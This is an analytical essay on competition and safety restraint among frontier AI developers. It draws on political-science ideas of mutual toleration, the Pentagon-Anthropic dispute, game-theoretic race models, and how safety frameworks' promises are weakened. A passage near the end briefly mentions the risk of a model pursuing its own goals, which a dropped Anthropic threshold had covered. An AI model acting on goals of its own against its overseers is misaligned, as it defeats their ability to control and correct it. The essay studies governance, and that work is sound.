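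The fear of a rival may be justified. Levitsky and Ziblatt ask parties to tolerate rivals who play by constitutional rules, but not a party that would abolish elections. Even so, acting against such a party can backfire. In his testimony on openparliament.ca, Ziblatt described how German parties used parliamentary procedure to exclude the radical right from debate, which let the radical right complain that the mainstream parties were breaking the rules. AI developers have no constitution to show which rivals they should tolerate. The nearest substitutes are the companies' own safety frameworks, and a company can always find something lacking in a competitor's framework.

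Ziblatt told Fitch that democratic competition depends on nobody monopolising power. This may be the hardest condition to meet in AI. A developer that believes the winner will have decisive power over everyone else cannot easily regard losing as a normal setback, even if it respects the people at the other company.

Toleration among rivals can also harm others. Levitsky and Ziblatt acknowledge that Democrats and Republicans came to tolerate each other after the Civil War only once they had abandoned the rights of Black Americans in the South. AI companies could likewise get along by agreeing to keep quiet about risks that fall mainly on the public.

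### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also come to see a company as a threat. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude became the first frontier model to run on its classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and Amodei refused.

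Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a procurement-law label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. The label is usually applied to companies with ties to hostile foreign governments. It can bar a company from defence contracts and keep other contractors from using its products in their military work. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that, hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide models for classified networks.

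The department argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces operate. Officials said they had no plans for either use, but did not want to ask a supplier's permission or risk losing a system during an operation. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His point has some merit, because Anthropic's executives answer to shareholders rather than voters.

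Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations and wanted to help defend the country, but he thought current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human involvement. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. An agency can often buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of these records into detailed profiles. A rule that permitted all lawful uses might therefore permit what Anthropic wanted to prevent. Amodei also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to use a wartime production law to force Anthropic to supply the model, which made little sense if the company was a security risk.

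OpenAI claimed to share many of Anthropic's concerns. Its agreement allowed all lawful uses but referred to existing legal limits and kept the model on servers where OpenAI could run its own safeguards. According to Axios, critics thought this left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Altman soon conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic and added wording against domestic surveillance. He had also said publicly that the government should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI took Anthropic's business but defended its right to exist. Levitsky and Ziblatt think political parties should treat their rivals in roughly this way.

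The case only partly fits Tushnet's definition of hardball. The government had the right to cancel the contract and buy from someone else, which would have been ordinary business. But it broke with the usual understanding of its power to apply a label meant for saboteurs when it used that label against an American company that had openly stated its terms. The stakes were lower than control of the national government, although both sides thought they were settling who would set the limits on military AI. It is much less clear that the government stayed within the law, which the definition also requires.

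Anthropic sued in March. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the label, finding that the government had probably punished the company unlawfully for speaking out. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, made under a different procurement law, while it considered the case. Anthropic could therefore keep working with other agencies but remained shut out of Pentagon contracts. Neither ruling was final. The two sides could evidently still deal with each other. Amodei met White House officials in April, after Claude Mythos Preview had shown what the company's models could do in cybersecurity, and in September he signed the White House accord beside the president.

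After the dispute, an executive at another company could conclude that it is safer not to state limits on military use, or to write them so that they add little to existing law. But Anthropic also gained support. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side. Anthropic kept its limits on military use even though it would lose a government customer. In the same week, citing competition, it loosened its promise to delay dangerous models, which it might have had to keep at the expense of the technical lead.

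Fear does not explain the government's conduct very well. Hegseth may sincerely have worried about a supplier having a veto, but the department had other suppliers and could do far more harm to Anthropic than Anthropic could do to it. In that respect the dispute resembles Levitsky's account of Hungary, where the main problem was an imbalance of power.

### Companies are not parties

Unlike political parties, which take turns in office, AI developers can all sell their products at the same time, so a company in second or third place still has customers and revenue. The technical lead has also changed hands several times since 2022, and the companies that lost it kept competing. So far, developers have had good reason to believe that they could win again, as the Federalists did, which helped them to give up power. That could change if companies came to expect AI to improve itself so quickly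 that an early lead would become permanent.

People at rival AI companies also know one another far better than members of hostile political camps usually do. Engineers move between the companies for higher pay or because they disagree with their employer. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI models, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. In the summer of 2025 the two companies tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. An engineer with former colleagues at a competitor has a fairly good idea of how careful its staff are, and is less likely to hold the exaggerated beliefs that Braley and colleagues found among voters. Familiarity does not always produce trust, however. Musk and Altman, for example, founded OpenAI together but ended up in court.

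Investors have even less reason for hostility. Google and Amazon own parts of Anthropic and compete with it, and Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Executives may lose a great deal when a rival overtakes their company, but a shareholder with money in several developers loses relatively little.

Far fewer people and investors move between American and Chinese developers, and both governments restrict the chip trade and investment that might otherwise connect these companies. Developers on each side know their foreign rivals mostly through published papers, released models and their own governments' warnings. Levitsky and Ziblatt's description of camps that rarely meet fits these developers much better than it fits OpenAI and Anthropic.

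## Competition: when holding back stops paying

Developers who like and trust one another can still race, because a company that trains its next model while the others wait may gain customers, investors and staff. Game theory can help show when that gain outweighs the benefits of joint restraint. The answer depends largely on how soon rivals notice a breach and how long they expect to keep competing.

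### A prisoner's dilemma that repeats

Suppose two companies decide each quarter whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each earns 3 points, and if both race, each earns 1. If only one races, it earns 5 and its rival earns 0. In a single quarter this is a prisoner's dilemma, since racing earns more whatever the rival does.

Because the companies will compete again, each can threaten to retaliate against a breach. If each holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, and then races in every later quarter, a breach brings a short gain and a long loss. Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on δ (delta), the weight a company gives to the next quarter relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9, a point next quarter is worth 0.9 of a point this quarter, and a point the quarter after that is worth 0.81.

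Let T be the payoff for racing alone, R the payoff for joint restraint and P the payoff for joint racing, and let k be the number of quarters before the rival detects a breach. A company that always holds back earns R every quarter. One that breaks the norm earns T for k quarters and P from then on. Adding up both streams of payoffs with their weights shows that restraint pays if

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

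With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If the rival notices a breach after one quarter, a company therefore holds back as long as its δ is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, holding back (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …) and breaching (5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) are both worth 6.

| Payoff for racing alone (T) | Quarters before detection (k) | Lowest δ at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
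| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.91 |

Restraint is much harder when detection is slow or the prize is larger, and both may well be true of AI. Outsiders may be slow to learn of a model that a company uses only internally. If that model speeds up the company's own research, racing alone could be worth far more than 5.

Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a company that expects its rival to race still does best by racing too. The condition also assumes a severe punishment. If a company responded to a breach by racing for only a few quarters and then stopped, δ would have to be higher for restraint to hold. In AI, the punishment is itself dangerous because a second company starts rushing. A company may therefore hesitate to punish a breach, and a rival that foresees this has less reason to hold back.

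### Believing that the race is almost over

The weight δ reflects both a company's patience and the chance that the race will continue into the next quarter. Suppose a company would value a point next quarter at 0.98 if it were certain the race would continue, and that its rival's cooperation will be worth nothing to it once the race ends. If the company sees a 10 percent chance that the race will end before next quarter, its δ falls to about 0.88, which is enough for restraint even if a breach goes unnoticed for three quarters. At a 25 percent chance, δ is about 0.74, and restraint fails if detection takes that long. At 50 percent, δ is 0.49, and the company races even if its rival would notice after one quarter.

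The same belief can also increase the gain from a breach. If a company expects the winner's lead to be permanent, racing alone looks worth about 9 points instead of 5. With a 25 percent chance of an early end, restraint then fails even if a breach is detected after one quarter, because 0.735 is just short of the required 0.75. If two developers wrongly believe that AI will soon improve itself so far that no one else can catch up, they have the same reason to race as if it were true.

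A known end date is even worse for restraint. In the last quarter, both companies race because there is no future cooperation to protect. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the quarter before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. Political parties can sustain restraint more easily because each election is normally followed by another, so δ in the formula is close to 1.

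Even during an agreed pause, the time available to respond to a breach can shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop advancing their AI while their stock of computing power keeps growing. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed. After two years, it would need less than six. The other country must therefore spend more on monitoring to respond in time, and after about 19 months in Gan's example, monitoring costs it more than the agreement is worth. The dates depend on invented inputs, but the general point seems sound, because a three-month delay in noticing a breach matters more when a country can advance further in three months.

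### When companies would rather stop together

Developers may prefer joint restraint to racing ahead alone, which puts them in an assurance game. The payoffs might then be 4 points each for joint restraint, 3 for racing alone, 0 for being left behind, and 1 each if both race. A company that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 4p points from holding back and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is at least 50 percent.

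That condition is harder to meet with several rivals if a single racer is enough to spoil joint restraint, because it then applies to the chance that all of them hold back. Suppose a company thinks each of three rivals is 80 percent likely to hold back, independently of the others. The chance that all three do so is 51 percent, so the company should hold back too. With a fourth such rival, the chance falls to 41 percent and the company should race, even though it trusts each rival as much as before.

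At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks in *Racing to Ruin*, which models two companies whose technology becomes both more profitable and more dangerous.

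In the model, each company weighs the gain from developing a little further against the added risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a company's profits by 4 percent. If that month adds a 2 percent risk of disaster, the company continues even if its rival has stopped. If it adds a 6 percent risk, the company would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. As the danger grows, companies that would have raced regardless can become willing to stop if they can count on each other to do the same.

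If two competing companies can each see immediately when the other stops, neither races past the point where the risk outweighs the gain, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If they find out only after a delay, the first to stop may fall far behind before the other responds, so both can keep racing indefinitely even though they would prefer to stop together.

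Trust matters too, because a company may suspect that its rival would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies with little trust always race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to the end. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, faster detection can even do harm, because a company that will soon learn of its rival's stop loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. Better information is therefore not always enough to secure restraint in an assurance game, particularly if each side hopes to stop second.

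### When only one side can retaliate

The calculations so far assume that the two companies can punish each other equally. *Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, 2021) examines what happens between political parties that cannot. It argues that a party refrains from using legal loopholes in election rules because it fears that its opponents will do the same when they are in power. The law determines how far each party could go if restraint broke down. When the limits are similar for both, each has a credible threat. But a party with much more lawful room to tilt elections has little reason to hold back, because its opponents cannot do it comparable harm in return.

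Their main case is the drawing of US electoral districts. The Constitution gives each state a number of seats in the House of Representatives but does not say where district boundaries should run. Suppose a state has 1,000 voters, half from each party, and ten districts of 100. A Republican mapmaker who puts 90 Democrats into each of two districts leaves 40 in each of the other eight. Republicans then win eight of the ten seats with half the votes.

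Both parties may gerrymander, but Democratic voters are more concentrated in cities, which makes them easier to pack into a few districts. According to *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies* (Helmke and Paine 2022), House maps were largely neutral between the parties from the 1970s to the 2000s. After the 2010 census, Republican state legislatures began to draw maps that strongly favoured their own party. Democrats found it harder to respond in kind. Their bill to require independent redistricting commissions in every state passed the House in 2019 and 2021 but failed in the Senate.

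A law that burdens some groups more than others gives a party an advantage only if those groups mostly vote for one side. Kroeger makes this point about voting restrictions in the University of Rochester's *Why don’t all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?* Rules that require photo identification or exclude former felons put more obstacles in the way of Black and Hispanic voters than of white ones. If race had little to do with how people voted, Republicans would gain less from such rules. Restraint could therefore collapse without any change in the law, because voters from different groups had sorted themselves into different parties.

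The payoffs of the repeated game roughly illustrate the effect. Suppose the favoured side would earn 2.5 points a quarter in open hardball, instead of 1. With detection after one quarter, the δ it needs for restraint rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it would earn 3, as much as under joint restraint, no amount of patience is enough, because it would lose nothing if restraint broke down. Restraint can then fail even if the weaker side is as willing to cooperate as ever, because, as Helmke and Paine note, it needs both parties, and either one can start hardball alone.

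Helmke and her colleagues add opportunity to Fishkin and Pozen's explanations for Republicans' greater use of hardball, without claiming to rule those explanations out. The events of 2025 partly support the role of opportunity. Texas Republicans redrew their state's map mid-decade to gain up to five seats, and California Democrats answered with a map designed to gain about as many. Retaliating was legally harder for the Californians because they first had to persuade voters to set aside an independent commission's maps, while the Texas legislature could act alone. The prospect of retaliation did not deter Texas.

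American AI developers have much the same legal freedom, so they differ mainly in resources. Google designs its own AI chips and can pay for research out of its advertising business. A start-up that rents its computing power and depends on new investment might not survive a long race at full speed, so its threat to answer a breach by racing is weak, and Google would risk less by breaking a norm between them. No developer seems that secure so far, but if one pulled far ahead in chips or money, this model predicts that restraint would suffer even if relations between the companies stayed friendly.

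### One company's restraint in a race of three

Most of these calculations involve two players. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models three competing companies and calculates how much each gives up by slowing down. The model runs from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. In the basic version, it devotes another 5 percent to safety and uses the rest to serve customers.

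A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning it. A company one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

Slowing down gives safety research more time to make later models less dangerous, but a single company has little incentive to do it. Each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest, but it keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner, including better odds of winning. The industry as a whole gains nothing from those better odds, because some company will win the prize anyway.

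Gan measures the difference by how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger for a company to accept it. The model measures danger as the sum of monthly catastrophe risks. Under a common rule that maximised the companies' joint value, another month would be worthwhile if it lowered that sum by 0.25 percentage points, which would just offset receiving the profits a month later. A racing company demands 8.3 points, about 33 times as much. It counts only a third of the danger, which raises the figure from 0.25 to 0.75, and the contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5.

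| Behaviour of the three companies | Safety share | Modelled risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All race | 5% | 75% |
| One holds back, the others race | 5% | 57% |
| All race | 25% | 53.6% |
| All follow a common rule | 5% | about 6% |
| All follow a common rule | 25% | 4.1% |

If one company cuts its research share from 50 percent to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs only to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about 27 percent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. By the model's formulas, the restrained company would arrive about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to roughly one in eighty.

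More safety research helps, but when the companies in the model spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety, they devote all the rest to capability research, and their greater speed cancels part of the benefit. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, since it leaves each company free to choose its speed. But the model probably exaggerates how far the companies would speed up. It ignores what customers pay them during the race, so they lose nothing by using all their computing power for research and safety. A real company that left none for customers would soon run out of money.

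The figure of 75 percent is also an assumption, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the model provides no evidence that AI is this dangerous. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, and the contest for the prize explains less of the difference. The rule is extreme, leaving 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research and stretching an 18-month period to 69 months. If the companies would accept at most a year's delay, the best common rule still leaves a 47 percent risk, not much lower than the risk if one company almost stopped alone.

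Adding competitors raises the risk in most versions of the model. The risk is 53 percent with two racing companies and 81 percent with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, spreading a fixed pool of resources over more companies shifts some of it from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, the companies race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

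In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share for the whole period, so it cannot react to the others as the race unfolds. This rules out the threat of responding to a breach, which is what sustains restraint in the repeated game. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) restores that threat by letting two companies change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the companies' AI models move further ahead of it.

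If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is intermediate, either racing or a slower pace that matches progress on safety can sustain itself. If it is high enough, keeping to the slower pace is in each company's interest and racing at every stage is not. As in the simple formula with δ and k, patience makes restraint easier, and a delay in seeing what a rival has built internally makes it harder. Real developers probably fall between the two models, because they can see and respond to one another's releases but don't know how much computing power a rival is using for research this month.

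### An experiment with an imaginary AI race

Few researchers have tested how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology, and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round.

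A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

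Each unsafe choice also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would lose everything. For a player who had always chosen unsafe, this risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and it was half that for a player who had done so half the time. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe could expect about 61 points each in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. On average, then, two players would do far better by both holding back in the 60 and 90 percent groups, but slightly worse in the 10 percent group.

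Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would choose unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, and that people with a greater taste for risk would choose it more often. The results supported neither prediction. In further analysis, they found that the rival's last move best predicted a player's choice. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe.

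Players who had fallen behind also chose unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the statistical evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among pairs who had both just chosen safe, being behind made a clear difference only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. Players who had just chosen unsafe did not become more cautious when they were ahead. Since the researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, a new experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

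The participants were also playing for small sums, and each risked only their own earnings. An AI company's recklessness may harm its rivals and the public, which could make real executives more careful, or less careful if others bear most of the harm. Still, imitation of a rival's last move fits the theory well. It can spread unsafe choices after a single breach, but two players who both start with safe choices may keep making them for a long time.

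### Limits that a rival can see

In all these races, a company that limits itself seems to put itself at a disadvantage, though it may gain something if others can see the limit and respond to it. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study people who let AI agents deal with strangers on their behalf. Each person chooses between an agent that can only cooperate and one that can also cheat, and each sees the other's choice before the agents act.

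Their example uses the same points as the repeated game above: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 5 for cheating a cooperator, 0 for the victim and 1 each for mutual cheating. Some people care only about the points. The others, whom Ao and Wu call conditional cooperators, get satisfaction worth 3 extra points when both sides cooperate. For them, mutual cooperation is worth 6, more than the 5 for cheating, so they are in an assurance game. They cooperate if they think the other side is at least 50 percent likely to do so.

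People cannot see one another's preferences. If only a third of the population are conditional cooperators, they don't trust strangers enough to cooperate, and everyone cheats. A visibly limited agent solves this problem because it cannot cheat. Its user doesn't have to prove good intentions, and another conditional cooperator who sees the limit will cooperate in return. In the example, some people choose limited agents once conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population. When conditional cooperators make up a third, 60 percent of them choose limited agents.

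But selfish people can see the limit too, and they exploit it. When a third of the population are conditional cooperators, users of limited agents earn 1 point on average, while selfish people earn 1.8. Ao and Wu assume that preferences spread over time if the people who hold them earn more points. The conditional cooperators therefore decline to a sixth of the population, and at that point nobody wants a limited agent and everyone cheats again.

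The decline can stop if people are allowed to refuse to deal with an agent that can cheat. Selfish people then have a reason to choose limited agents too, since otherwise nobody will do business with them. Everyone can earn 3 points, and selfish people lose their advantage. This outcome is not certain, because the same rules also allow outcomes in which selfish people still do better.

The idea applies only partly to AI developers. A developer's visible and lasting limit could reassure a rival that would rather hold back too, as in the assurance game, where the rival needs to be only 50 percent sure that the developer will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same limit would remove the threat of retaliation that restrains the rival. A rival certain that the developer will never race can take 5 points every quarter without retaliation. A limit that lapses when others race preserves the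 threat, which is one argument for competitor clauses, the passages in safety frameworks that make a company's restraint depend on what its rivals do.

A developer's limits are also harder to trust than those of an agent that cannot cheat, because the company can usually amend them. The developer also cannot refuse to compete with a less careful rival, but its customers can refuse to buy from that rival, much as people in the model refuse to deal with unlimited agents. If enough large customers bought only from developers that accepted outside checks on their safeguards, even a developer that cared only about profit would have a reason to accept them. Customers have less influence over when a company trains its next model, and they may well want that model.

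## How promises are weakened and withdrawn

A competitor clause may deter rivals from racing, but it also lets a company drop a limit without breaking its own rules. Companies can also revise a promise openly, or keep its wording and quietly fail to follow it. They can also make small, defensible changes until little of the promise is left.

The way a promise is weakened affects whether critics notice and protest. An open revision gives them a specific change to protest and a known date for it. If a developer or state quietly stops complying, critics may never find out unless an employee tells someone. Gradual drift can happen entirely in public and still draw no protest, because no single step seems important enough.

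### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest safety framework, and its changes are the best documented. The first version, of September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models, in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In a passage quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic also committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level.

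Williams and Freund note that the exception for competitors at first applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was probably imminent. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception in a footnote. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. The main promise still stood, but ordinary competition could now trigger the exception.

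Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define its tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. On May 14, it made its ASL-3 security standard easier just before having to meet it for the first time later that month. It changed a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued, and may well be right, that few employees would be capable of such a theft and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards.

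Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, publish a risk report every three to six months, and grade itself against safety goals it has made public. Stricter measures, such as security that could stop most state-backed thieves, are now recommendations, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

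The remaining promise to delay is in an appendix on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which the policy defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it can "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors". It also promises a significant effort to match any better safeguard that it could adopt as easily as a rival did, though this may not involve a delay.

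These conditions do not cover the race that most worries people. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all three months away from a highly capable model, and one of the rivals is careless. The appendix does not require Anthropic to wait, because it has no clear lead and cannot show that all its competitors are safe. Anthropic also does not have to wait if it doesn't know how careful its rivals are. The appendix concedes that Anthropic will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

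Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it might lower if rivals were careless, but now starts with weaker ones, which it strengthens if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. If every developer adopted the new rule, each could wait for evidence of the others' precautions and none would have to go first. Anthropic says it will try to set an example, but the appendix does not make this a condition.

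By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Version 3.2 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors, more power to check the company by letting it request outside reviews of risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) left most employees less able to check the company. It promises fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, whereas version 3.0 had promised them to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic explained that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

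The appendix now also states that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations it does not list. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), and Amodei presented the company's measures as voluntary. Version 3.4 was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic's policy page. Anthropic also plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, to complement policies against deploying dangerous models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

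### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI added its own competitor clause when it revised its safety framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks in the world have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

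Like Anthropic's 2024 clause, OpenAI's makes strong safeguards the default but lets the company lower them if a rival is careless. OpenAI must announce the change, which is valuable because others would know at once that it had used the clause. The condition about overall risk is much weaker than it sounds, because once a careless company is selling a dangerous capability, a second source may add little risk. OpenAI could therefore meet the condition just when the danger to the public was greatest.

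The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also means that the least careful developer would largely determine how careful OpenAI had to be. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a competitor releases a similar model with safeguards of 6. OpenAI could lower its own to 7. If another competitor then releases one at 4, OpenAI could go down to 5 and still be the more careful company.

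The clause may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules. Since then it has added stricter requirements, including safety cases. Its own security incidents led it to tighten its requirements, though it could have cited the carelessness of others as a reason to relax them.

### Limits on military use

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

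Google openly deleted that list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and a colleague, James Manyika, explained the change by saying that companies were competing for AI leadership in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer ruled out weapons. Staff resisted the change much less than they had resisted Maven. Google had dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 over protests against a contract with the Israeli government, which may have discouraged others from protesting.

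OpenAI loosened its limits in smaller steps. It prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when it removed those words from its usage policy in a general rewrite of the page. It did not draw attention to the change, but the news site The Intercept noticed it two days later. The new policy still prohibited using the models to develop weapons or harm people, and OpenAI said it wanted to permit work such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency. By December it was working with the defence company Anduril on systems for defending against drones. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and in February 2026 it agreed to provide models for all lawful uses on classified networks.

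Many people would defend helping the armed forces repair software or stop a drone from killing soldiers. Few of them would have had reason to object to OpenAI's first step. By the last step, the company could cite two years of military work.

### Promises that a company quietly fails to keep

OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control future, much more capable AI. In May 2024, after the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had not withdrawn the promise, and outsiders could not see how it allocated its computing power, so for ten months they could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping it.

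Anthropic's failures in the same period were much less serious, and it reported them itself. Its log of policy revisions includes an October 2024 review of how well it had followed the policy's first version. The company had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It had also replaced some of the test tasks that the policy specified, and one set of tests was not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

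Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models noticeably more dangerous. It extended the testing interval to six months and concluded that its policies needed to be more flexible. A three-day delay hardly matters, and rushed tests may be worse than late ones, but a company that changes a rule whenever it struggles to follow it will always appear to comply.

### How departures become normal

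The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation comes to accept what its own standards once treated as a warning. She developed the idea in a 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

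Rubber rings were supposed to seal each joint in the space shuttle's boosters, and the design did not allow for gas to damage them. Engineers found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, decided that the joint had enough safety margin, and kept flying. When they found worse damage on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. In January 1985, a shuttle launched in unusually cold weather returned safely, but with the worst leakage so far. On the evening before Challenger's launch, when the forecast was even colder, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the evidence.

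Vaughan found that each decision followed the official procedure and relied on the one before it, so the limit of acceptable damage kept rising. She found little sign that people had knowingly broken safety rules to save money or time. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule made delay seem like the choice that needed justifying. Information about the joint also became scattered among many people, few of whom saw the whole pattern.

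*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to AI, where all three conditions she described are easy to recognise. Developers release a model, see no disaster, and can treat its level of risk as the new baseline. Competition replaces the launch schedule as the source of pressure, and secrecy between and within companies scatters the evidence. Chris Painter of METR similarly warned of a "frog-boiling" effect from Anthropic's new policy, in which danger increases gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

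Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated research several times, which makes it a good place to look for drift. Before 2026, one threshold was a model that could fully do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that threshold and left only a more demanding one based on the pace of AI progress.

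To meet the threshold by that route, Anthropic must see or expect progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible main cause. Because AI progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times better, a ninefold gain overall, so two years of progress in one would bring an 81-fold gain. In July, version 3.4 added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down just as much.

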